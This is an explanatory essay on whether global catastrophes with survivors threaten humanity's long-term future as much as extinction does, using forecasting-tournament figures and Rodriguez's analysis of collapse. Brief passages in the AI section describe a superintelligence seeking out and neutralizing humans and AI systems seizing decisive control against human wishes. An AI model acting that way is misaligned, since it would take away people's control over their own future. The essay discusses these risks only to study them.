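# Global catastrophes as a route to existential catastrophe, and why advanced AI may be an exception

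## Global catastrophe, existential catastrophe and the argument that links them

A global catastrophe is an event that kills hundreds of millions of people or more but leaves survivors, such as a pandemic that kills one person in ten worldwide. An extinction event is a chain of events that directly kills all humans, such as the spread of a pathogen engineered to kill everyone. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would cause this loss, but so could other events. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilization never returns.

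Pandemics, nuclear war and most other hazards on this scale seem much more likely to cause a global catastrophe with survivors than to kill everyone. For people concerned mainly with the distant future, the importance of such a catastrophe depends on whether the survivors and their descendants rebuild civilization. The long-run damage is small if they nearly always do. But if there is even a modest chance that they don't, these more common disasters may threaten the long-term future about as much as the rarer ones that kill everyone at once. Nick Beckstead made this last argument in 2015 and named advanced AI as a possible exception.

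### What the definitions leave open

Most later writers start from the definition in Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently ruin most of its potential for desirable development. The definition does not depend on a death toll. A war that killed nine people in ten would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even if rebuilding took a very long time. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context. A bloodless seizure of power could qualify if it ended in lock-in, a state in which nobody can displace the established values or rulers.

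Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but stagnate permanently, never reaching what he calls technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. It may reach maturity in a way that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it with good prospects and later ruin them. The second class includes "unrecovered collapse", the most relevant route here from a global catastrophe to an existential one. Civilizational collapse is the worldwide failure of government and of the systems that supply food, water and power. Recovery means regaining industrial technology and resuming progress.

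Bostrom's definition does not settle whether a catastrophe with survivors is existential. He thinks one might expect people to rebuild even after a global thermonuclear war, and that anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. In a note he suggests possible reasons, such as the permanent destruction of some critical resource, or a discovery that cannot be erased and lets tiny groups bring down civilization. He also worries that researchers will drift towards studying global catastrophes that carry little or no existential risk.

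In 2020 Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened Bostrom's definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, but she shows that "potential" is ambiguous. Suppose a worldwide dictatorship will almost certainly last until humans die out, with about a 1 percent chance that somebody overthrows it. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it. Greaves finds that conclusion unacceptable. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future, and she would accept either 50 or 90 percent as the fraction.

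Survivors of a collapse, like the subjects of that dictatorship, might recover, and their odds are better. If nine in ten collapses end in recovery and the tenth loses everything, a collapse reduces the future's expected value by about a tenth. This is an enormous loss, but it falls well short of Greaves's threshold, so on her definition the collapse is not an existential catastrophe when it happens. Classifying each disaster as existential or not would hide losses of this kind. It is safer to work with the conditional existential risk, which is the probability that a global catastrophe, once it has happened, ends in an existential one.

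The second place is the term "global catastrophic risk". Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) applies it to risks that could be bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, anything from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Other writers use it for any event that kills a large share of the world's population, and some stretch it to cover the Second World War. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, a hazard that could not affect the long run is not a global catastrophic risk, so using this definition means assuming the link that needs an argument, which a definition by death toll avoids.

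### Why some people set extinction apart

In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1 percent might prevent nearly all of human history.

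Bostrom calculates that if the planet can sustain a billion people for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. The last 1 percent in Parfit's example would be about 80 million of today's eight billion people. On this way of counting, the loss of those future lives matters far more than the 80 million deaths themselves. Bostrom's figure leaves out space settlement and digital minds, either of which would make it much larger.

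Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 percent war would still have the whole future ahead of them, which may be too optimistic. Let *V* be the value of the future that peace would bring, and *c* the conditional existential risk after that war. Leaving aside the immediate deaths, which are small beside *V*, the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is *cV*, and the difference between that war and extinction is (1 − *c*)*V*. The second difference is larger, as Parfit claimed, as long as *c* is below one half, and few people who write on the subject would put it higher. But ranking the two wars as threats also requires their probabilities. If *c* is 10 percent, the war with survivors loses a tenth of *V* and the war without survivors loses all of it, so the expected losses are equal when the first war is ten times as likely as the second. Someone can therefore agree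 with Parfit about how bad extinction would be and still conclude that wars with survivors make up the larger share of the danger.

All of this assumes that it would be bad if future people never existed, which philosophers dispute. Greaves notes that extinction is enormously bad on a totalist view, where the goodness of a history is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, where the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people. Views that give strong priority to relieving suffering are less likely to imply that extinction is bad, and some writers hold that an early end to humanity would be good on balance because of the harm humans do to other species.

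### Beckstead's argument

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015), written for the Open Philanthropy Project (now called Coefficient Giving), Beckstead addresses readers who already believe that the moral value of the very long-term future overwhelms other considerations. He had defended that view in his dissertation, but here he accepts it for the sake of argument and does not enter the dispute over future people. Many such readers also believed that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its prospects more or less intact, and he argues against this second belief. Someone who rejects the first belief may still have excellent reasons to prevent a disaster that would kill hundreds of millions of people, but those reasons come from the deaths themselves and depend little on Beckstead's argument.

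He avoids the existing vocabulary to keep the long-run question open, and speaks instead of two levels. A "level 1" event, which corresponds to a global catastrophe, is a continuous chain of events involving the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. A "level 2" event, which corresponds to an extinction event, is a continuous chain of events involving the extinction of humanity. He concedes that some events don't fit neatly into either level.

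He then contrasts two schools. Supporters of the extinction focus (his "level 2 focus") think people who care about the long run should work almost exclusively on extinction events. He associates this school with the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research group at Oxford), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which studies risks from advanced AI), and many people in the effective altruism movement. He himself supports a dual focus, which means working on global catastrophes as well, because their threat to humanity's potential is not small compared with that of extinction events.

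Beckstead begins with the progress of the last few centuries, both in science and technology and in areas such as democracy and the abolition of slavery. This progress was unprecedented, and scholars disagree about what caused it. When he asked historians whether industrialization was bound to happen, he got conflicting answers. David Christian thought its most general features were essentially inevitable for a species that can pass on knowledge as humans do. Joel Mokyr thought that without one unusual scientific culture in Europe, the world would never have had antibiotics or digital computers.

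He believes that an extinction event is much less likely than a lesser global catastrophe for every hazard he knows of, with the possible exception of advanced AI. He expects most people who favor focusing on extinction to agree.

They would resist the next step. Beckstead says there is some "highly uncertain" probability that civilization would not fully recover after a global catastrophe, although he guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not. His general reason is that little is known about recovery. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5 percent of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed a far larger share, but it came before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. He compares humanity to someone who knows nothing about trees and would be unwise to assume that a sapling will still grow into a redwood after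 losing 40 percent of its branches.

This argument counts against certainty that civilisation would recover, but it cannot establish whether the probability that a global catastrophe leads to an existential one is one in a thousand or one in five, and the conclusion depends on which it is. The more specific mechanisms in the post therefore matter more. A catastrophe might destroy the institutions that keep science going, or shift power towards authoritarian states. It might also be a risk factor, meaning that it raises the probability of existential catastrophe without being one itself, by leaving the world weaker when a second disaster strikes. Beckstead also considers effects that could reduce the risk, such as the chance that a catastrophe would serve as a warning. He judges that they do not outweigh the harms, but admits that he would find this hard to justify formally.

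Finally he multiplies. A hazard's direct risk is the probability that it causes an existential catastrophe at once, chiefly through extinction. Its indirect risk is the probability that it causes a global catastrophe which later leads to an existential one, or in symbols:

indirect risk = (probability of a global catastrophe) × (conditional existential risk)

The break-even rate is the conditional existential risk at which the indirect risk equals the direct risk. It is the direct risk divided by the probability of a global catastrophe. For example, a hazard with a hypothetical 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 0.02 percent chance of causing extinction has a break-even rate of 2 percent. If more than 2 percent of such catastrophes ended in permanent loss, most of that hazard's threat to the long-term future would come from catastrophes with survivors.

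Beckstead gives no figures for his own multiplication. His summary states that, for almost every hazard, the total risk from events that could kill a substantial fraction of humanity is "at least in the same ballpark" as the total risk from potential extinction events. In the body of the post, he only "would guess" that the two are in "the same rough ballpark". The weaker claim is still enough for his argument, because the case for focusing on extinction events depends on the indirect risk being negligible. But he compares only total risks, and one may be easier to reduce than the other even if they are equal.

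### The possible exception for advanced AI

Beckstead commits to very little on AI. He calls it a "possible exception" and says his argument is "most debatable" there. In discussing the individual hazards, he leans slightly the other way, suggesting that purposeful misuse of advanced AI is "arguably more likely" than extinction caused by a powerful agent with misaligned values. GiveWell's original blog post, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, closes by describing AI as the most plausible area where an extinction event "may be comparably likely" to a less extreme catastrophe.

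This exception concerns the ratio between the likelihood that an AI system kills everyone and the likelihood that it causes a lesser catastrophe. If the two were equal, the break-even rate would be 100 percent, and the indirect risk could match the direct risk only if survivors never recovered. Separately, AI disasters might differ from others in how often survivors recover. The poorer the prospects of recovery, the more important it is to prevent AI disasters that leave people alive.

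Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, who had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was by then an analyst at GiveWell, as a spokesman for the focus on extinction. Muehlhauser had earlier argued for treating AI as special. He wrote that humans are adaptable, and that enough of them to preserve the species would survive most nuclear wars, pandemics and supervolcanoes, some in bunkers already stocked with food and medicine. A machine superintelligence "could intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" whom it recognized as threats to its goals. This is a real difference, but for the other hazards Muehlhauser establishes only that the species would survive, not that civilization would recover, which is the question Beckstead raises.

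Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different difficulty in a comment on the GiveWell page. He wrote that with AI, one has to distinguish human extinction from the extinction of technological civilization, and that the first is substantially more likely than the second if things go badly. Machines that killed everyone could build their own civilization. The long-run loss would then depend on how much less valuable that civilization was than the one people might have had, and on whether it survived. Bostrom's definition allows for this because he counts any Earth-originating intelligent life as "humanity".

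An existential catastrophe might also occur without mass deaths. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against human wishes, and they might do so without killing everyone, or even many people. If nobody could ever reverse the takeover, it could be an existential catastrophe immediately, without a collapse and failed recovery first. Beckstead's two levels are based on the number of deaths, so they classify such cases poorly.

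People who share Beckstead's starting assumption have since moved in this direction. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that they now worry much more often about outcomes such as an extreme concentration of power, which need not kill anyone. She is not sure they are right to, because she argues that most attempts to shape the distant future have effects that fade, whereas extinction clearly lasts. One commenter replied that preventing extinction has lasting effects only if the risk later falls and stays low, since otherwise extinction is only postponed. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that the human species survives in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, which a third commenter disputed. If MacAskill is right, most of the direct risk from AI comes from takeovers that leave survivors, and counting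 only extinctions would miss most of that risk.

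## How much likelier catastrophes are than extinction

Beckstead's argument rests on a multiplication for which he gave no figures. Forecasters have since supplied some of them. Let E be an extinction event, C a global catastrophe with survivors, and r the conditional existential risk. For any one hazard,

total risk = P(E) + P(C) × r

where P(E) is the direct risk and P(C) × r is the indirect risk. The break-even rate is then P(E) / P(C). The formula for total risk has no term for a takeover that kills few people, so for AI it probably gives too low a figure.

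### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two) and 80 experts on existential risk or on particular hazards.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), which uses the results, describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, they showed everyone the forecasts and arguments of other teams. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, but according to the Forecasting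 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few changed their minds.

The organizers defined a catastrophe as more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it. Today that would be over 800 million people. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

The organizers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more for coming close. The hope is that people who do this well also forecast the events themselves well, but for long-range forecasts there is little evidence either way. Waiting for the outcome won't help much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if AI has killed nobody by 2100, that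 will hardly show whether 3 percent or 0.4 percent was the better forecast.

The organizers feared that debating how a pathogen might kill everyone would produce dangerous information, so they asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for written reasons.

The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100. Most come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and the nuclear experts' figures come from a companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* ("XPT" is the tournament's abbreviation). A disaster that kills everyone also kills more than 10 percent, so the last column subtracts the extinction figure from the catastrophe figure, then divides the extinction figure by the result. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' rate is 0.074 / (4 − 0.074), or about 1.9 percent.

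| Hazard | Forecasters | Over 10% dead | Fewer than 5,000 left | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7.4% |
| Non-anthropogenic events, such as asteroid impacts | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
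| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 33% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |
| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 43% |

By the superforecasters' estimates, a nuclear catastrophe with survivors is about 53 times as likely as nuclear extinction. If more than one such catastrophe in 53 ended in permanent loss, most of the long-run danger from nuclear weapons would come from wars that leave survivors. The threshold is about one in 80 for engineered pathogens and about one in 550 for natural pathogens. People can be very optimistic about recovery and still think it would fail that often.

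AI is different from the other hazards in that superforecasters thought a catastrophe with survivors less than five times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought it only three times as likely. The indirect risk from AI would exceed the direct risk only if survivors suffered a permanent loss more than a fifth of the time, or more than a third of the time on the experts' figures. Beckstead guessed at roughly this pattern in 2015. AI catastrophes with survivors could still be important, since r, the chance of such a loss, may be higher for AI than for other hazards.

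A break-even rate compares two parts of one hazard's risk and doesn't measure how large the hazard is. The non-anthropogenic rate of 9 percent stands out from the others, but both of the parts it compares are tiny.

The indirect term can also change how hazards compare. Suppose r is 5 percent for every hazard. On the superforecasters' medians, the total risk from nuclear weapons then rises from 0.074 to 0.27 percent, while the total for AI rises only from 0.38 to 0.47 percent. This makes AI less than twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons, down from about five times when counting extinction alone. If r were above roughly 14 percent for both, nuclear weapons would be the greater threat.

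The AI figures also depend heavily on the date. The superforecasters' break-even rate for AI is only about 1 percent for the period to 2030, but 4 percent for 2050 and 22 percent for 2100. The nuclear rate also rises, from 0.2 to 1.9 percent, but remains far lower. So in 2022 these forecasters saw AI as an exception because of systems they expected later in the century.

### Nuclear and biological specialists

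Nuclear experts' forecasts give a break-even rate of 7.4 percent, about four times the superforecasters' rate. More than one nuclear catastrophe in 14 would have to end in permanent loss before the indirect risk exceeded the direct risk. Beckstead's argument is therefore harder to support on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters', though still much easier than it is for AI. Much of the disagreement over nuclear extinction came from uncertainty about nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight.

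Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the institute, reports that seven biorisk experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from engineered and natural pathogens combined at 1.01 percent. Superforecasters put it at 0.012 percent, more than 80 times lower.

Answers to another question give a lower bound on the experts' break-even rate. Clancy reports that domain experts in the main tournament gave a 10.25 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100, and an 8.14 percent chance that a natural one would. A pathogen cannot be more likely to kill 10 percent than to kill 1 percent, so the probability of a biological catastrophe should be no more than the sum of these, about 18 percent. This makes the break-even rate at least 6 percent.

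The rate is probably much higher. Superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was five times as likely to pass the 1 percent mark as the 10 percent mark, and a natural one three to four times as likely. If the experts' estimates fell off at the same pace, their break-even rate for pathogens would be around 30 percent, close to the AI experts' rate for AI. This is a rough calculation from two surveys, one of which had seven respondents. Clancy, however, finds a similar pattern by another method, with the two groups disagreeing most about the worst outcomes. He estimates that the experts' forecasts imply annual mortality from advanced biotechnology about 20 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, but an annual extinction risk 140 times as high.

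On the superforecasters' figures, AI is an exception to Beckstead's argument, while pathogens clearly support it. On the specialists' figures, engineered pathogens may be a second exception. This seems plausible because somebody could design a pathogen to kill everyone, whereas a natural pathogen that kills too many of its hosts tends to run out of people to infect.

### How much the figures can bear

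Each break-even rate in the table is calculated from two medians, so it may differ from the rate a typical forecaster believes in. For example, three people might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 4 and 10 percent, and the chance of extinction at 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1 percent respectively. The medians are 4 percent and 0.1 percent, which give a rate of 2.6 percent. But the three people's own rates are 100 percent, 0.25 percent and 1 percent, so the median rate is 1 percent. Finding out what forecasters believe would require calculating each person's rate and then taking the median.

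This matters because individual answers varied so widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's forecasts into annual risks, leaving out answers of exactly zero. For AI, the forecaster at the fifth percentile gave an annual extinction risk of about one in 80 million, or roughly one in a million by 2100. The superforecasters' median is nearly 4,000 times that.

The totals don't quite fit together either. The superforecasters' medians for separate hazards add up to about 8 percent for catastrophe, not far below the 9.05 percent they gave for all causes. For extinction, the separate medians add up to less than half a percent, but they gave 1 percent for all causes. Medians need not add up, and hazards that nobody asked about could explain some of the gap. Still, a discrepancy this large suggests that the extinction estimates, which are the numerators of all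 the break-even rates, are much less reliable.

Selection may have raised the experts' rates. About 42 percent of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9 percent of superforecasters, and the institute had recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk. Its staff told a commenter that they expected their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe and extinction than attendees at an ordinary health security conference. People who study extinction probably give it more weight than other specialists do, which would raise P(E) by a larger factor than P(C).

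Participants with the best reciprocal scores were less worried. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the AI medians were 1.82 percent for a catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction, according to Hadshar. That makes the break-even rate about 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the top fifth of AI experts. If these people are also better at forecasting the distant future, AI is much less exceptional than the headline medians suggest. But these groups included just 16 superforecasters and five experts. They also tended to give lower estimates for the other hazards, so the gap between AI and the rest may remain.

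The format of the question may matter even more. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. When readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the tournament's estimates had the same problem, an employee replied that practiced forecasters and people with settled views were probably less susceptible, but acknowledged that there is very little research on low-probability forecasting. If percentages do inflate the smallest probabilities, the extinction figures are too high by a larger factor than the catastrophe figures, and the true break-even rates are lower, which would strengthen Beckstead's argument. Cutting the superforecasters' nuclear extinction estimate to a tenth, for example, would lower the nuclear break-even rate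 from 1.9 to about 0.2 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. The clearest failure among them concerns AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But people who did well on the short-range questions had no consistent view of the long-range risks, so their record gives little help in choosing between the superforecasters' rates and the experts'.

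Underestimating AI progress probably lowered the estimates of AI risk. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Faster progress would not necessarily raise the break-even rate, though, because it would also make AI catastrophes with survivors more likely.

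### Older and newer estimates

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey of experts. Respondents gave a 10 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 1 percent chance that they would cause extinction, which gives a break-even rate of about 11 percent. For superintelligent AI they gave 5 percent for both outcomes. Taken literally, this means that any AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The match may just reflect rounding and a small sample, but some people evidently saw AI as all or nothing before Beckstead wrote.

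In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the probability of existential catastrophe in the hundred years to 2120 at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, and 1 in 6 from all causes together. Existential catastrophe here includes collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so these estimates correspond to the total in the formula, not to P(E). Calculating a break-even rate from them would also require a separate estimate for catastrophes.

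Ord's estimates can still be compared with the tournament's. Someone who accepted his figure for nuclear war and the superforecasters' 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe would have to believe that at most about one such catastrophe in 40 is existential, counting extinctions. For engineered pandemics, no value of r could reconcile the two sets of estimates, because Ord's 3.3 percent is four times the chance that superforecasters gave to an engineered pathogen killing even a tenth of humanity. For AI, his 10 percent is close to the AI experts' 12 percent chance of any catastrophe. Someone who accepted both figures would have to believe either that nearly all AI catastrophes are existential or that many existential catastrophes from AI kill relatively few people.

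Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that this is surprisingly confident and that the estimates could conceivably be off by a factor of 10 or 50. He also finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only a system that seizes power or also includes deliberate misuse or a gradual loss of control.

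The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* looked more closely at the disagreement over AI, using forecasts from 22 people, some very worried about AI and some not. The median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The median chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within a five-year period was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the skeptics. The existential figure is thus more than half as large as the figure for mass death in the concerned group, and about an eighth as large among the skeptics. The 60 percent threshold raises these ratios because it excludes milder disasters. Still, both groups thought a sizable part of the danger was existential,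 though they disagreed widely about how large the danger was.

The newest figures, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked a panel of AI experts to consider two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. A catastrophe again means that more than 10 percent of people die within five years. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe and 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent separately, which avoids the problem with ratios of medians. The median share was about 67 percent with rapid progress and 30 percent with slow progress.

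If AI progresses rapidly, experts now expect most catastrophes to come from AI, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 ranked nuclear weapons first. The 2026 questions cover catastrophes but not extinction, so the answers update only the denominator of the break-even rate. The 22 and 33 percent from 2022 remain the best available figures for AI, though they come from forecasters who had badly underestimated how fast it would advance.

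### Why smaller disasters are more common

There is also a reason, independent of anyone's forecast, to expect catastrophes to outnumber extinctions. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that the severity of many kinds of disaster follows a power law. If s is the share of humanity that a disaster kills, the chance of a disaster at least that bad is proportional to

1 / s<sup>α</sup>

where α differs between kinds of disaster. When α is 1, a disaster ten times as deadly is ten times as rare.

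Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds roughly this pattern. Steinhardt took lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen of them (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics) killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade. Eleven of those seventeen have happened since 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year, and the fitted curve implies a rate of about 0.002 a year for events that kill 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 2023 and 2100 is about 14 percent, between the superforecasters' 9 percent and the experts' 20 percent for all causes.

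The historical record is patchy. Steinhardt suspects that older disasters are missing from the lists, and the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm. The curve also becomes unreliable at the far end. Extended to 100 percent, it gives an extinction rate of 0.0002 a year and a break-even rate of 11 percent. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, long enough for about 40 extinctions at that extinction rate. The real curve must fall faster as it approaches extinction, presumably because the last survivors are the hardest to reach.

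Ord similarly uses humanity's long survival to show that the natural extinction risk must be very low in any one century. This supports a low break-even rate for natural hazards, but it is much less reassuring about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, none of which has existed for even a century. A power law fitted to famines and plagues is an even weaker guide to an adversary that might hunt for survivors.

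The shape of the curve also affects r, because most events that pass the 10 percent mark don't pass it by much. With α equal to 1, half of them kill less than 20 percent of humanity and only one in five kills more than 50 percent. r is an average over all of these events, and the milder ones are presumably much easier to recover from. If a tenth of the disasters that kill more than half of humanity end in permanent loss, and none of the smaller ones do, r is 2 percent, almost exactly the superforecasters' break-even rate for nuclear weapons.

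For the same reason, a lower threshold might barely change the indirect risk. Beckstead's "hundreds of millions" of deaths starts well below the tournament's 800 million. Lowering the threshold to 400 million would double P(C) on this curve and so roughly halve the break-even rate, but survivors would be most likely to recover from the added catastrophes. Most of the indirect risk comes from the rare catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity but not everyone.

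## Whether collapse would kill the survivors

A global catastrophe would most directly become an existential one if the survivors died out too. A war or pandemic could leave some people alive but wreck the systems that bring them food, water and power, and hunger, disease or fighting could then kill them within a generation. Few people have studied this possibility closely. The most detailed attempt is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She assumes a collapse in which nearly all of the world's critical systems stop working at once for more than six months, and asks how likely extinction would then be in three cases.

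| Case | Killed at first | Left alive | Other damage | Survivors she expects after the famine and fighting | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | 10 million to 100 million | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 2, such as a nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
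| 3, such as a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez attached a range of probabilities to each phrase. According to a commenter on her post, "very unlikely" meant 1 to 10 percent. She also writes that the extra obstacles in Case 3 raise her estimate by 10 to 20 percent over Case 2. If she means percentage points, her estimate for Case 3 is between 11 and 30 percent. At one point she calls extinction "fairly likely" in Case 3, but this contradicts her summary and her conclusion and looks like a slip. She calls the work a first step, and reports spending about an hour each on whether scattered survivors would find each other and whether natural disasters would kill those who remained.

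### What the survivors would live on

Survivors would have some time before they had to produce their own food. They could live on what remained from before the collapse, such as food in shops and grain stores, fuel in tanks, medicines, tools and books. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. The supplies would last longer if fewer people shared them.

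*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) cites an estimate that the world stores about nine months' worth of food. If shared perfectly, that would feed the four billion survivors of Case 1 for a year and a half and the 800 million of Case 2 for more than seven years. The Case 2 figure falls to a little over three years if the war destroyed 55 percent of the stocks, as Rodriguez assumes. In Case 3, most of the food would spoil before anyone could eat it. Rodriguez similarly estimates that stored food would last several months to a year for a population in the billions, and between one year and a decade or more in Case 2.

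These figures are very rough. A commenter notes that stocks just before the northern harvest are only about half their year-end size. In an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez gave much lower figures for Case 1, of days for supermarket food and a week or two for grain. That is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same interview that many countries hold six months of grain.

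After the grace period, people would have to farm, fish, hunt or gather. Rodriguez thinks there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, and that at least a tenth of them could keep farming without global trade or industry. This alone would leave more than 50 million people who already know how to feed themselves.

Others would have to learn, and some explorers in the past failed to. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes well-equipped European expeditions that starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved Henrich's explorers, and found nearly all of it. Survivors would also have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and plastic bottles, which make the hardest skills less necessary.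 She guesses that 5 to 25 percent of the inexperienced could keep themselves alive while they learned. Using a technique while starving is much harder than reading about it, but the species could survive even if only a small fraction of people managed it.

Rodriguez expects terrible violence while food is short. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after disasters, but victims of ordinary disasters can expect outside help, and these survivors could not. She thinks the fighting would subside once few enough people remained for the land and leftover supplies to support, which in Case 1 means a fall from four billion survivors to 10 to 100 million. So even though she is optimistic that humanity would avoid extinction, nearly everyone who lived through the first disaster might die in the second stage.

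In Case 2 the survivors would also face cold and fallout. The models Rodriguez cites for a war between the United States and Russia show temperatures falling by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10 °C in the Southern. She expects farming to remain possible in some places, especially New Zealand and Australia. An older study of a 10,000-megaton war found lethal fallout across 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now total about 2,500 megatons, so she scales this down to 7.5 percent. Many people live on that land, and some abandoned reactors might also melt down (Australia has only one), but large areas would stay habitable.

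### Whether modern systems would fail together

Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere in Case 1, since four billion people could probably keep critical systems running somewhere. Dartnell and several Princeton academics who study systemic risk disagree. They think collapse is likely at 50 percent mortality or even lower, because modern systems are efficient in ways that make them fragile.

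Pooled reserves are one source of fragility. Hospitals, banks and power companies keep smaller safety margins than they would need on their own, because each can borrow from the others in an emergency. This works well when emergencies come one at a time, but when several come together, everyone needs to borrow at once and one failure causes the next. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran simulated power companies, each supplying ten cities, and chose the safety margins. Companies that could shift power between cities were 35 times as likely to fail in all ten at once. Specialization also creates fragility, because a manufacturer that makes each part in a different factory can lose its whole output by losing one factory.

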